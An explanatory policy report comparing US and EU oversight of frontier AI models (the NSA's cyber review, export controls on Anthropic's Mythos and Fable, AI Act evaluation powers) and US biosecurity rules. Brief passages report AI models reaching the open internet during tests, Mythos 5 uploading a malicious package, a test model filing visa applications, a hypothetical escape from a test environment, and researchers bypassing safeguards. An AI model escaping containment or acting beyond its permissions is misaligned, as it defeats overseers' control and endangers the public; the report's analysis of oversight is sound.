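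Contracts are more promising as a way to share information. The fictional provider from earlier sections could require the ministry to report serious faults, thefts of the model's parameters and unexpected dangerous capabilities. The ministry could agree to this without revealing its operations or giving up any lawful use. The provider could then correct the public version. It would still need permission to pass classified findings to the AI Office, and it might lose the contract to a supplier that doesn't require these reports.

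### How civilian and military AI affect each other

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf et al., 2024), written before the dispute over Claude, argued that the debate about dangerous models had concentrated on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected how armed forces were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and target selection.

The paper argues that commercial models learn from enormous collections of text that include personal information, and that nobody has a reliable way to stop that information from contributing to surveillance or targeting. Adversaries can also obtain many of the same models, and someone who plants misleading material online might corrupt a model that an army later uses. The paper concludes that it may be necessary to separate military AI from commercial models and personal data.

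Governments have since moved away from separating military and commercial models, but the security argument for separation still has some force. The Pentagon conceded in Judge Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If opacity is the problem, replacing Anthropic with a competitor does not solve it. Better testing might help, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before operational use. Complete separation would be expensive, since the military would need its own frontier models. It would also remove the link between a military model and a civilian product, and in practice the AI Office's authority over a model largely depends on that link.

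Deborah Cheverton's *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argues that civilian rules affect defence even where a law exempts it, by changing which products companies offer and adding to the cost and risk of development. Court rulings on civilian AI could also change what the public and the law allow the military to do. Cheverton therefore wants defence officials to help shape civilian rules rather than rely on their exemption.

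Her paper is more a forecast than a measurement of effects, but the mechanism is plausible for general-purpose models. A provider that has to evaluate a model for civilian customers can reuse much of that work for a ministry. If it finds the civilian rules too burdensome, it may delay or withdraw a model that the ministry also wanted. The civilian rules have the most influence while the ministry buys a version of the civilian product, and less as the two versions diverge.

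## How do US security agencies review new models?

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, is responsible for the US federal government's main review of new models, even though most of those models will go to civilians. President Trump set up the review on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). This is nearly the reverse of the EU's approach, in which a civilian office supervises the most capable models but has less authority as a model moves into security work.

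### The order step by step

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities". The benchmark is a set of scored tasks, which presumably include finding software flaws and writing code that exploits them. A model that reaches a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model".

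The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The "determination" could mean setting the threshold or designating each model, and it probably means both. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, points out that an intelligence agency makes the decision, not a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The order mentions NIST only as one of the bodies the three departments must consult.

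A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often count back from the public release instead, which will usually be later.

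Suppose the fictional provider from earlier sections is American and plans to give a new model to its partners on 1 March 2027. The government could get access from 30 January, and the public might not get the model until April. The provider's own staff could have been using it since autumn 2026, because the order does not cover in-house use.

The government also helps the developer choose which trusted partners get early access. This access is meant to let the operators of power grids, banks and hospitals use the model to find and repair software flaws before criminals get a similar tool. For the same reason, the order directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they search for flaws and distribute patches.

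Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

In one respect, the US benchmark is a better trigger than the EU's computing threshold, because it can catch a model that became good at hacking with little training. But the EU's threshold is public, so a provider can work out for itself whether its model exceeds it. Because the US test and its pass mark are secret, a provider can only find out whether its model is covered by asking the government, which makes the first step less optional than it looks.

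Keeping the test secret makes its results more reliable. Developers train models on so much online text that published test questions would soon end up in the training data. A company could also tune a model to score just below a published threshold.

### From the withdrawn draft to an unpublished framework

The order is a smaller version of an earlier plan. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company kept it from the public. The White House had an order ready in May but postponed the signing. *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) describes visible disagreement inside the administration about how far to go.

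The original draft called for up to 90 days of government access, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Tech Jacks Solutions, a weaker source, says the leading developers wanted 14 days. It also says Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly lobbied the president before the White House pulled the draft. The White House has not confirmed either report. If the figures are right, the final 30 days are much closer to what the developers wanted than to the original draft.

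The order also required a "voluntary framework", a document with the detailed terms of the review. A White House official said it was complete by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the White House then decided not to publish the final version. Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmark and its thresholds are classified but the framework is not. The good reason for hiding the test therefore does not apply to the framework, which mainly sets out a procedure.

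Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on meetings that White House staff held with invited companies on 4 August. Based on their account, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered frontier model must be closed-source (the developer does not let others download it), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.

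"State of the art" is a relative standard, so it rises as models improve. A model with the skills Mythos had in April 2026 might not count as state of the art in 2028, even though it could still break into a badly protected water company. That may be acceptable if defenders have fixed the flaws it could exploit by then, but many small utilities probably won't have.

The exemption for open models is harder to defend. R&D World puts the cheap open models below the order's cyber threshold. If so, the exemption makes little difference today, but it will matter once an open model passes the threshold. A check before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can withdraw a closed model if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall an open model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

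The reported security rules seem sensible. During the 30 days, reviewers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log everyone who does. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract hackers, and these rules would reduce that risk.

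Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Reviewers therefore see nearly the same model that customers will get, but only after its developer has tested it and perhaps used it in-house for months.

### Who has read it and who takes part

Only selected companies have seen the framework, which leaves out most smaller and open-source developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish it. The group, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. Secrecy is probably a minor problem for a company whose model is too weak to be covered, but it is a real one for a company that is about to reach the frontier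 and cannot plan for a review whose terms it hasn't read.

Federal agencies also faced a lawsuit by early September, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when policy analyst Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

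The government has not published a list of participants. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The three developers that commented on the draft are the most likely participants. OpenAI has confirmed that it showed the government one model, GPT-5.6, before release, but that was in June, before the framework existed.

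### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice chairs include Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary involved in the dispute with Anthropic. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries among the other members. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the task force has no statutory authority. It can therefore advise and coordinate but cannot make binding rules for companies.

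The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The task force did commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The June order doesn't include the last two subjects, so the administration seems to have accepted that a cyber benchmark is too narrow.

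The task force will also carry out an accord that Trump signed with AI companies in September. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that six frontier developers are involved and that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which suggests it is not legally binding.

Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). If it works, it could narrow the information gap, because a defence official would learn about faults in civilian models that the armed forces also use. Nothing published so far provides for the Pentagon to warn civilian customers in turn.

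Michael's role is also awkward because he wrote the risk assessment that the Pentagon used against Anthropic, and Anthropic would now have to report its most embarrassing failures to him. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A developer has a reason to report as little as possible if it expects an official to use its reports against it. The task force's leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate late notification, but it is unclear how they could enforce this without a law.

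### Is the review voluntary?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has in effect started to license frontier models and that the review is voluntary "in name only".

Most of his evidence comes from the six weeks after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

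*What Should Be Done* (June 2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank further to the right, reached much the same conclusion, so the complaint is not just partisan.

Officials continue to call the framework voluntary, citing the text of the order. Section 3(c) rules out mandatory licensing, and there is no penalty for not participating. Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have imposed a licence without a statute, which the order does not invoke, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

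That is probably right about a formal licence, but courts act only when somebody sues. OpenAI agreed to a request, so it had no government decision to challenge. A company that receives such a request can comply and lose a few weeks, or refuse and risk a dispute with a government that is also a large customer and has other legal powers over it. Most companies would comply, whatever the arrangement is called in the order.

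Conner has weaker evidence that this is a *system*. The export controls came seven weeks before the framework was complete, so they cannot have punished Anthropic for declining to join it. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Two episodes in one month do not prove that every later release needed approval. The Congressional Research Service still treats refusal as a realistic possibility and lists it among the ways the review could miss important models.

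"De facto licensing" therefore seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, but it is unproven for the review since August. The best test would be how the government responds when a developer releases a covered model without any review. If it did nothing, Conner's claim would look much weaker. This may already have happened without outsiders knowing, because the list of participants is secret.

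In some ways an informal system is worse for developers than a licence. A licensing law would normally set published criteria and a deadline, and require reasons for a refusal that a court could review. Conner worries that, without such rules, a president could approve one company's model while holding back a competitor's, or choose only one political party as a "trusted partner" ahead of an election. He has no evidence that either has happened, but he argues that nobody would find out if it did, which is hard to dispute while the framework remains secret. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Several bills would replace the voluntary system.

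### What the NSA is well placed to find

The NSA knows things about cyberattacks that no civilian tester does, such as which flaws foreign intelligence services are exploiting and which defences have failed, and it can put such cases into a classified benchmark. A civilian tester might find that a model solves 80% of a set of published hacking exercises but would struggle to tell whether the model could break into a real, well-defended network.

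The agency's staff also have security clearances, so they could close the testing gap for the Pentagon's version of a model. But the order does not require such a test or mention different versions of one model.

It provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". If the NSA found that a model could break into a common type of industrial controller and shared the finding, the developer could add safeguards and the clearinghouse could organise a patch.

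But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, and unpatched flaws help it do that. It has a new model for 30 days before the hospitals and utilities get access. The order does not expressly require the NSA to pass on every flaw it finds in that time, so the public has to trust it to put defence first.

### What it may miss

The benchmark measures one kind of danger, while the EU's code of practice has providers assess at least four. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the NSA's threshold. This may rarely happen with frontier models, which tend to be good at many things, but it is a bigger problem for specialised models such as the protein model ESM3. Reviewers may check for biological risks once they have a model, especially if the framework's "national security risks" include them, but nothing published requires it.

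Loss of control is harder to cover because a capability test measures what a model can do when asked, not what it does unasked. A review of a nearly finished model also comes too late to prevent accidents during development, like those disclosed in July 2026. The reporting system Michael is building might still help others learn from such accidents.

A cyber benchmark does not cover harms to consumers, such as fraud, discrimination or bad medical advice. The omission matters because no other federal body conducts a comparable review of frontier models for these harms.

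The public also doesn't see the reasons for these decisions. If the NSA decides a model is safe enough, nobody outside can check the finding or learn from the method. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, objects to relying entirely on faith in institutions instead of verifiable evidence. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but the government could publish the number of models reviewed, the kinds of risk tested and the names of the participants without helping attackers much.

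The order gives developers no way to appeal a designation, and it states that it creates no rights enforceable against the United States. A developer could go to court over a formal measure, as Anthropic did over its supply-chain designation, but it would have much less to challenge if an official simply asked it to wait.

The review covers what criminals or foreign states could do with a model but not what US agencies do with it, which is its largest omission on the subject of national security exemptions. NSPM-11, which Trump signed three days after the order, tells security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service, and makes the agencies responsible for ensuring that those systems are reliable and controllable. The NSA therefore reviews new models and is also likely to use them. It has good reasons to care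 whether a model is reliable, but fewer to ask whether the government should use it for surveillance.

### What remains for the civilian testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, is the main civilian tester. It replaced the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, a month before the order, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The order does not mention CAISI or cancel these agreements.

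| | Review led by the NSA | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework | Voluntary agreements with individual developers |
| Subject | Advanced cyber capabilities, and perhaps other national security risks | Frontier capabilities and AI security more broadly |
| When it gets a model | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before release, and under the older agreements afterwards too |
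| Known developers | None officially named | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Power to stop a release | None under the order | None |

CAISI's main advantage is its broader scope. NIST described the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as covering "a range of risk areas", which could include biology and loss of control. Testing after release also matters, because users find ways around safeguards that nobody discovered in the first month.

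The Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's older agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. The new agreements cover more developers, but CAISI still depends on the companies' consent. A developer with limited time before a launch will probably prioritize the NSA's review, because the White House backs it.

The sensible division would have the NSA test what requires secret knowledge and CAISI test the rest and publish its methods. This could happen informally, since the framework reportedly involves officials from across the administration, some of whom may come from CAISI. But the order does not require the NSA to tell CAISI what it finds, so if a model tries to escape its test environment during the NSA's 30 days, the civilian experts on that problem may never hear about it.

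## Can Europe examine a model that the United States restricts?

Unlike CAISI, the AI Office can demand access to a frontier model and fine a provider that refuses. But most frontier models are American, and in June 2026 the US government cut off all foreign users of two of them by letter. An EU agency eventually tested the more tightly restricted of the two, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agency seems to have got access because Anthropic agreed, not because the Commission used its AI Act powers.

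### From a request to a fine

The powers legally belong to the Commission, which acts through the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, Article 88 makes them exclusive, so a national authority can ask the Commission to act against a model's provider but cannot act itself.

*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, reports that the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool and may use its formal powers if these fail. Under Article 91, the office can then request the documents the provider has to keep and any other information it needs.

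Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, where the member states sit. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can do this to check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only after finding the information from Article 91 insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, without that step. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt such an investigation with an alert supported by a simple majority of its members. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

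The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission, when evaluating a model, ask for its parameters, its source code, the servers it runs on, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of what the testers do. Otherwise, the provider could read the testers' prompts and learn which dangerous abilities they were looking for.

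Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the fictional provider turned over €20 billion, it could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing access to a model, but only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and only after hearing the provider's side. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

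### Where the powers stop

The Act applies only to models on the EU market, so the AI Office probably has no authority over a model that an American company supplies only to American customers. The Future of Life Institute thinks the Act might still apply if another company built such a model into a product and sold the product in the EU, but nobody has confirmed this reading.

Mythos 5 is a harder case. Anthropic limited it to selected partners, but it shares its underlying model with Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public worldwide with stronger safeguards. Under the Commission's broad view of what counts as one model, selling Fable 5 in Europe would bring Mythos 5 within the Act too, even if no European customer had Mythos 5. Anthropic could dispute this.

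Confidentiality rules limit what the office can do with its findings. Outside experts must protect what they learn, and the Commission has to consider any contracts they had with a provider in at least the previous twelve months. It generally may not disclose business secrets or other confidential information from formal proceedings. These rules should reassure a provider worried about competitors, but they do not release an American company from US secrecy or export law.

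The office also has few people for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the staff supervising general-purpose models grow to at least 160 by 2030. The Commission expects a new EU evaluation capacity to start supporting the office in 2027.

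### Europe's wait for Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations an early version of Mythos through Project Glasswing. No EU body was among them. *The Decoder*'s "The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic" pointed out in May that EU regulators depended on companies to volunteer access. OpenAI had just offered the Commission access to a cyber model, but the Commission did not yet know whether that access would go to the AI Office, the AI Office's parent department or ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

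Thirty members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access to Mythos. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed" once the AI Office's powers began in August.

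Anthropic offered ENISA access to an advanced AI security model after a meeting with Commission officials in San Francisco on 29 May. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model, and that ENISA had no active access at that point. So when the US order came two weeks later, ENISA lost the offer rather than existing access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) overstates this loss by describing the agency as "cut off". Some early Glasswing members, including the security company Dragos, kept access to the April preview.

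### The US export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department often uses such letters to stop sales of chips to particular Chinese customers. This letter covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

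Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

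Neither ground fits very well. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

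The legal doubt matters for a European regulator because it is greatest for the most limited kind of access, sending prompts to a model. If the department's old opinions are right, an official in Brussels who sends prompts to a server in California receives no export. Sending the official a copy of the model's parameters, which the AI Act also lets the Commission request, looks much more like an ordinary export.

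On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about access for its other partners at home and abroad. The formal order had lasted 18 days, but the government kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5.

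### Did ENISA's access rest on the AI Act?

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA also had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had come out a week earlier. The Commission said that Anthropic had granted access after "constructive engagement", according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026). This wording suggests an agreement, and the Commission did not mention a decision under Article 92.

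Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission, not ENISA, the power to demand access to a model. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* presents the tests as an early example of the Act at work and credits Article 55, but that article contains the provider's duties.

The Act may still have helped. Anthropic knew that the Commission would be able to demand access from August, and a company may prefer to agree terms before a regulator imposes them. However, OpenAI offered access in May, before the Commission could compel anyone. The Commission has not said whether Anthropic's position changed, or why.

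The announcement named only ENISA, so the AI Office probably had no access of its own at that point. But ENISA supports the Commission department that contains the office and could pass on its findings, though it is unclear whether Anthropic's terms allow that.

| | ENISA's access to Mythos 5 | An evaluation under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Apparently Anthropic's consent | A Commission decision |
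| Who tests | ENISA | The AI Office, or independent experts for the Commission |
| Purpose | Defensive use only | Checking compliance or investigating systemic risk |
| Version | Mythos 5, but not the newer Mythos 5.1 | Any version that the Act covers and the evaluation needs |
| Depth of access | Not public | Up to everything the provider's own staff can reach |
| If the provider refuses | No penalty | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

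Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use the model only for defensive purposes and did not get Mythos 5.1. Europe was probably not singled out over Mythos 5.1, because the UK's AI Security Institute reportedly did not get it either. The restriction to defensive use matters more. ENISA can presumably use the model to find and fix flaws in European software, but a regulator would also want to know how capable the model is at attacks, and how it behaves when nobody has asked it to attack anything.

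Incidents involving Anthropic's models are a good reason to ask that second question. The day before ENISA's access became public, the company disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

### The case for restriction and the case for inspection

*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) describes the letter as showing that the US government feared Chinese and Russian military intelligence would use the models. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. An official who believes that a hostile intelligence service might be using a dangerous model has reason to stop access before working out exceptions. Every additional organisation with access, including a friendly regulator, also gives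 hackers another target.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejects the claim by some Europeans that the order was a "kill switch" aimed at them. The facts mostly support him, since American customers also lost access to the models and the stated targets were China and Russia.

The security case for restricting Fable 5 is weaker than the case for restricting Mythos 5. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified, according to Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but CAISI also tested the safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and greater offensive abilities in practice, so limiting its users is easier to justify. Even then, the letter of 26 June shows that the department could exempt named organisations, so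 it could have exempted an allied regulator.

Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so under a statute with a fair and transparent process. This objection has some force because the letter was secret and, according to the company, lacked a detailed explanation of the security concern.

Europe can argue for inspecting Mythos 5 even if the model is not on sale there, because European hospitals and power companies run much of the same software as American ones, and a thief who stole the model could attack them just as easily. Without its own access, the AI Office has to rely on the provider's account of the danger, or on tests by a foreign government that does not have to explain them.

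Europe caused some of the delay because it had no secure arrangement ready when Anthropic made its offer. A Commission action plan from July promises a "blueprint" for access to advanced cyber models by the end of 2026, and ENISA is helping to build a secure testing platform. The Record notes that the plan has no legal force, and the plan itself acknowledges that access increasingly depends on "provider-specific and often non-European decisions". A blueprint may make favourable decisions easier to obtain, but access would still depend on them.

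### When Washington and Brussels give opposite orders

The US order ended 33 days before the AI Office's powers began, so no company has yet had to choose between obeying the US government and obeying the AI Office. Suppose the Commission orders the fictional provider, an American company, to open its model for evaluation, and the Commerce Department then forbids access by any foreign national. The provider would almost certainly obey the Commerce Department, because breaking US export law can be a crime. Anthropic complied with the US order within hours.

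The Commission could then try to fine the provider. The provider would reply that it had no lawful way to give access in time, and the Commission would have to take proportionality into account. The Commission could also order the provider to withdraw the model, but this gives it no leverage if the US order has already removed the model from Europe. Its remaining leverage would come mainly from the provider's other products and from diplomacy. A security restriction in one country can therefore make a civilian regulator's powers in another ineffective, even though the law granting those powers has not changed.

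The Commission could partly work around a US restriction by appointing independent experts who are US nationals and work in the United States, though sending their technical findings to Brussels might itself need a licence. It could also request documents under Article 91, but would face the same difficulty if they contain controlled information. An exemption for allied regulators, written into the US order from the start, would be much more reliable, but only Washington can grant it.

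### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Access to a model is of limited use to a regulator if the important discovery comes from a model it does not know about. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first. They are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms, and see no immediate threat to the public.

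Britain learned of the discovery from the US government. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the finding was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. Three days before the companies' announcement, the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards.

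It is unclear what any EU body was told, or when. Some member states may have heard through their intelligence services, which would not necessarily have informed ENISA or the AI Office.

The AI Act probably did not require the companies to tell the AI Office. The duty to report serious incidents does not obviously cover a weakness that a model finds in a laboratory before anyone exploits it. Companies must notify the Commission about a very large model, but the notification would reveal only that the model exists, not what it has discovered. The Commission can now request information under Article 91, but the companies could answer that an unreleased model is not on the EU market, or that US law forbids them to reply. Anthropic had promised the US government in June that it would share its threat intelligence before publication and quickly report serious ways to bypass its safeguards.

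There is a good argument for telling very few people about such a discovery, since a leak could help attackers before anyone has replaced the weak algorithms. But replacing them takes time, and European governments and banks need that time as much as American ones do. The companies or the US government could warn ENISA that the switch to newer standards should happen sooner. This would pose little risk to secrecy, because the warning need not reveal the method.

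## What does oversight of dangerous biology teach?

Governments have regulated dual-use research, which biologists define as work that can help or harm, for longer than they have regulated AI. The main US rules apply separately to federally funded research, laboratories that hold listed pathogens, and purchases of synthetic DNA. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes overlapping policies, some of which set requirements and others only guidelines.

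Suppose three laboratories want to alter the same dangerous virus. One belongs to a university with federal grants, one to a company that takes no federal money, and one to the army. An accident could be equally bad at any of them, but they have different duties.

### Rules that follow federal money

The United States issued its first government-wide policy on dual-use research in March 2012, after a public dispute over experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) required regular reviews of research that the government funded or conducted. According to HHS, the US health department, it covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. A 2014 policy assigned much of the reviewing to universities and other institutions, and guidance in 2017 added a special review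 before the government funded work that might produce a pandemic pathogen.

*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined these policies, with an effective date of 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The order also required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. On 7 May, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, stopped accepting applications for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

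The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than 14 months and was issued on 20 July. It drops the list-based approach of the earlier policies and applies to any biological agent. It bans federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of causing one, if the consequences for society could be serious. One is making an agent more transmissible. A single independent board must review research that only *could* lead to such an outcome, to check that the research will stay outside the banned category.

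A researcher whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours. Otherwise, the researcher and the institution can lose their current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The board can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared their work not dangerous.

Some microbiologists think the ban is too broad. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than prohibit research that helps to detect and treat disease. The objection has some merit because the definition includes changing which species an agent infects, which scientists sometimes do to study a disease in animals. How broad the ban is in practice will depend largely on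 how the board interprets "serious" consequences.

The policy was only partly in operation by late November 2026. Federal agencies had been due to issue their guidance by mid-month, but Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still described the research flagged by NIH as paused. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page confirms that the pause will last until the agency sets its own requirements. In practice, many laboratories were therefore still working under the 2025 suspension.

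### Is privately funded research covered now?

The US government acknowledges in a footnote to the July policy that stopping dangerous research at all US entities would require a new statute.

The fictional company therefore has no duties under the policy. The government "strongly encourages" it to adopt equivalent procedures. It also warns that failing to do so could count against the company if it later applies for federal money, but this doesn't matter to a company that never intends to apply.

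The university has to check all its life sciences research, whoever pays for it, and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous privately funded work to its main federal funder once a year. But the ban applies only to federal money, so the university could perhaps do the banned experiment with a private donor's money and report it. A clause in the 2025 order might prevent this by requiring grantees to certify that they do not conduct or fund such research, but the wording is ambiguous and may cover only research abroad.

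The 2025 order also gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal funding and propose any legislation they needed. That deadline passed in November 2025. The July 2026 policy leaves the matter to a working group that will "explore" the options.

The policy covers the army laboratory because it applies to agencies that conduct research as well as those that fund it, and it has no national security exemption. If a project is critical to national security and its potential benefits exceed its risks, the head of an agency can ask the board for a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days instead of the usual 90.

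The ban also excludes work done entirely on a computer, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. A federally funded laboratory could use a protein model such as ESM3 to design a dangerous agent, and the ban would apply only once someone planned to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the administration chose to monitor AI in biology rather than stop funding it.

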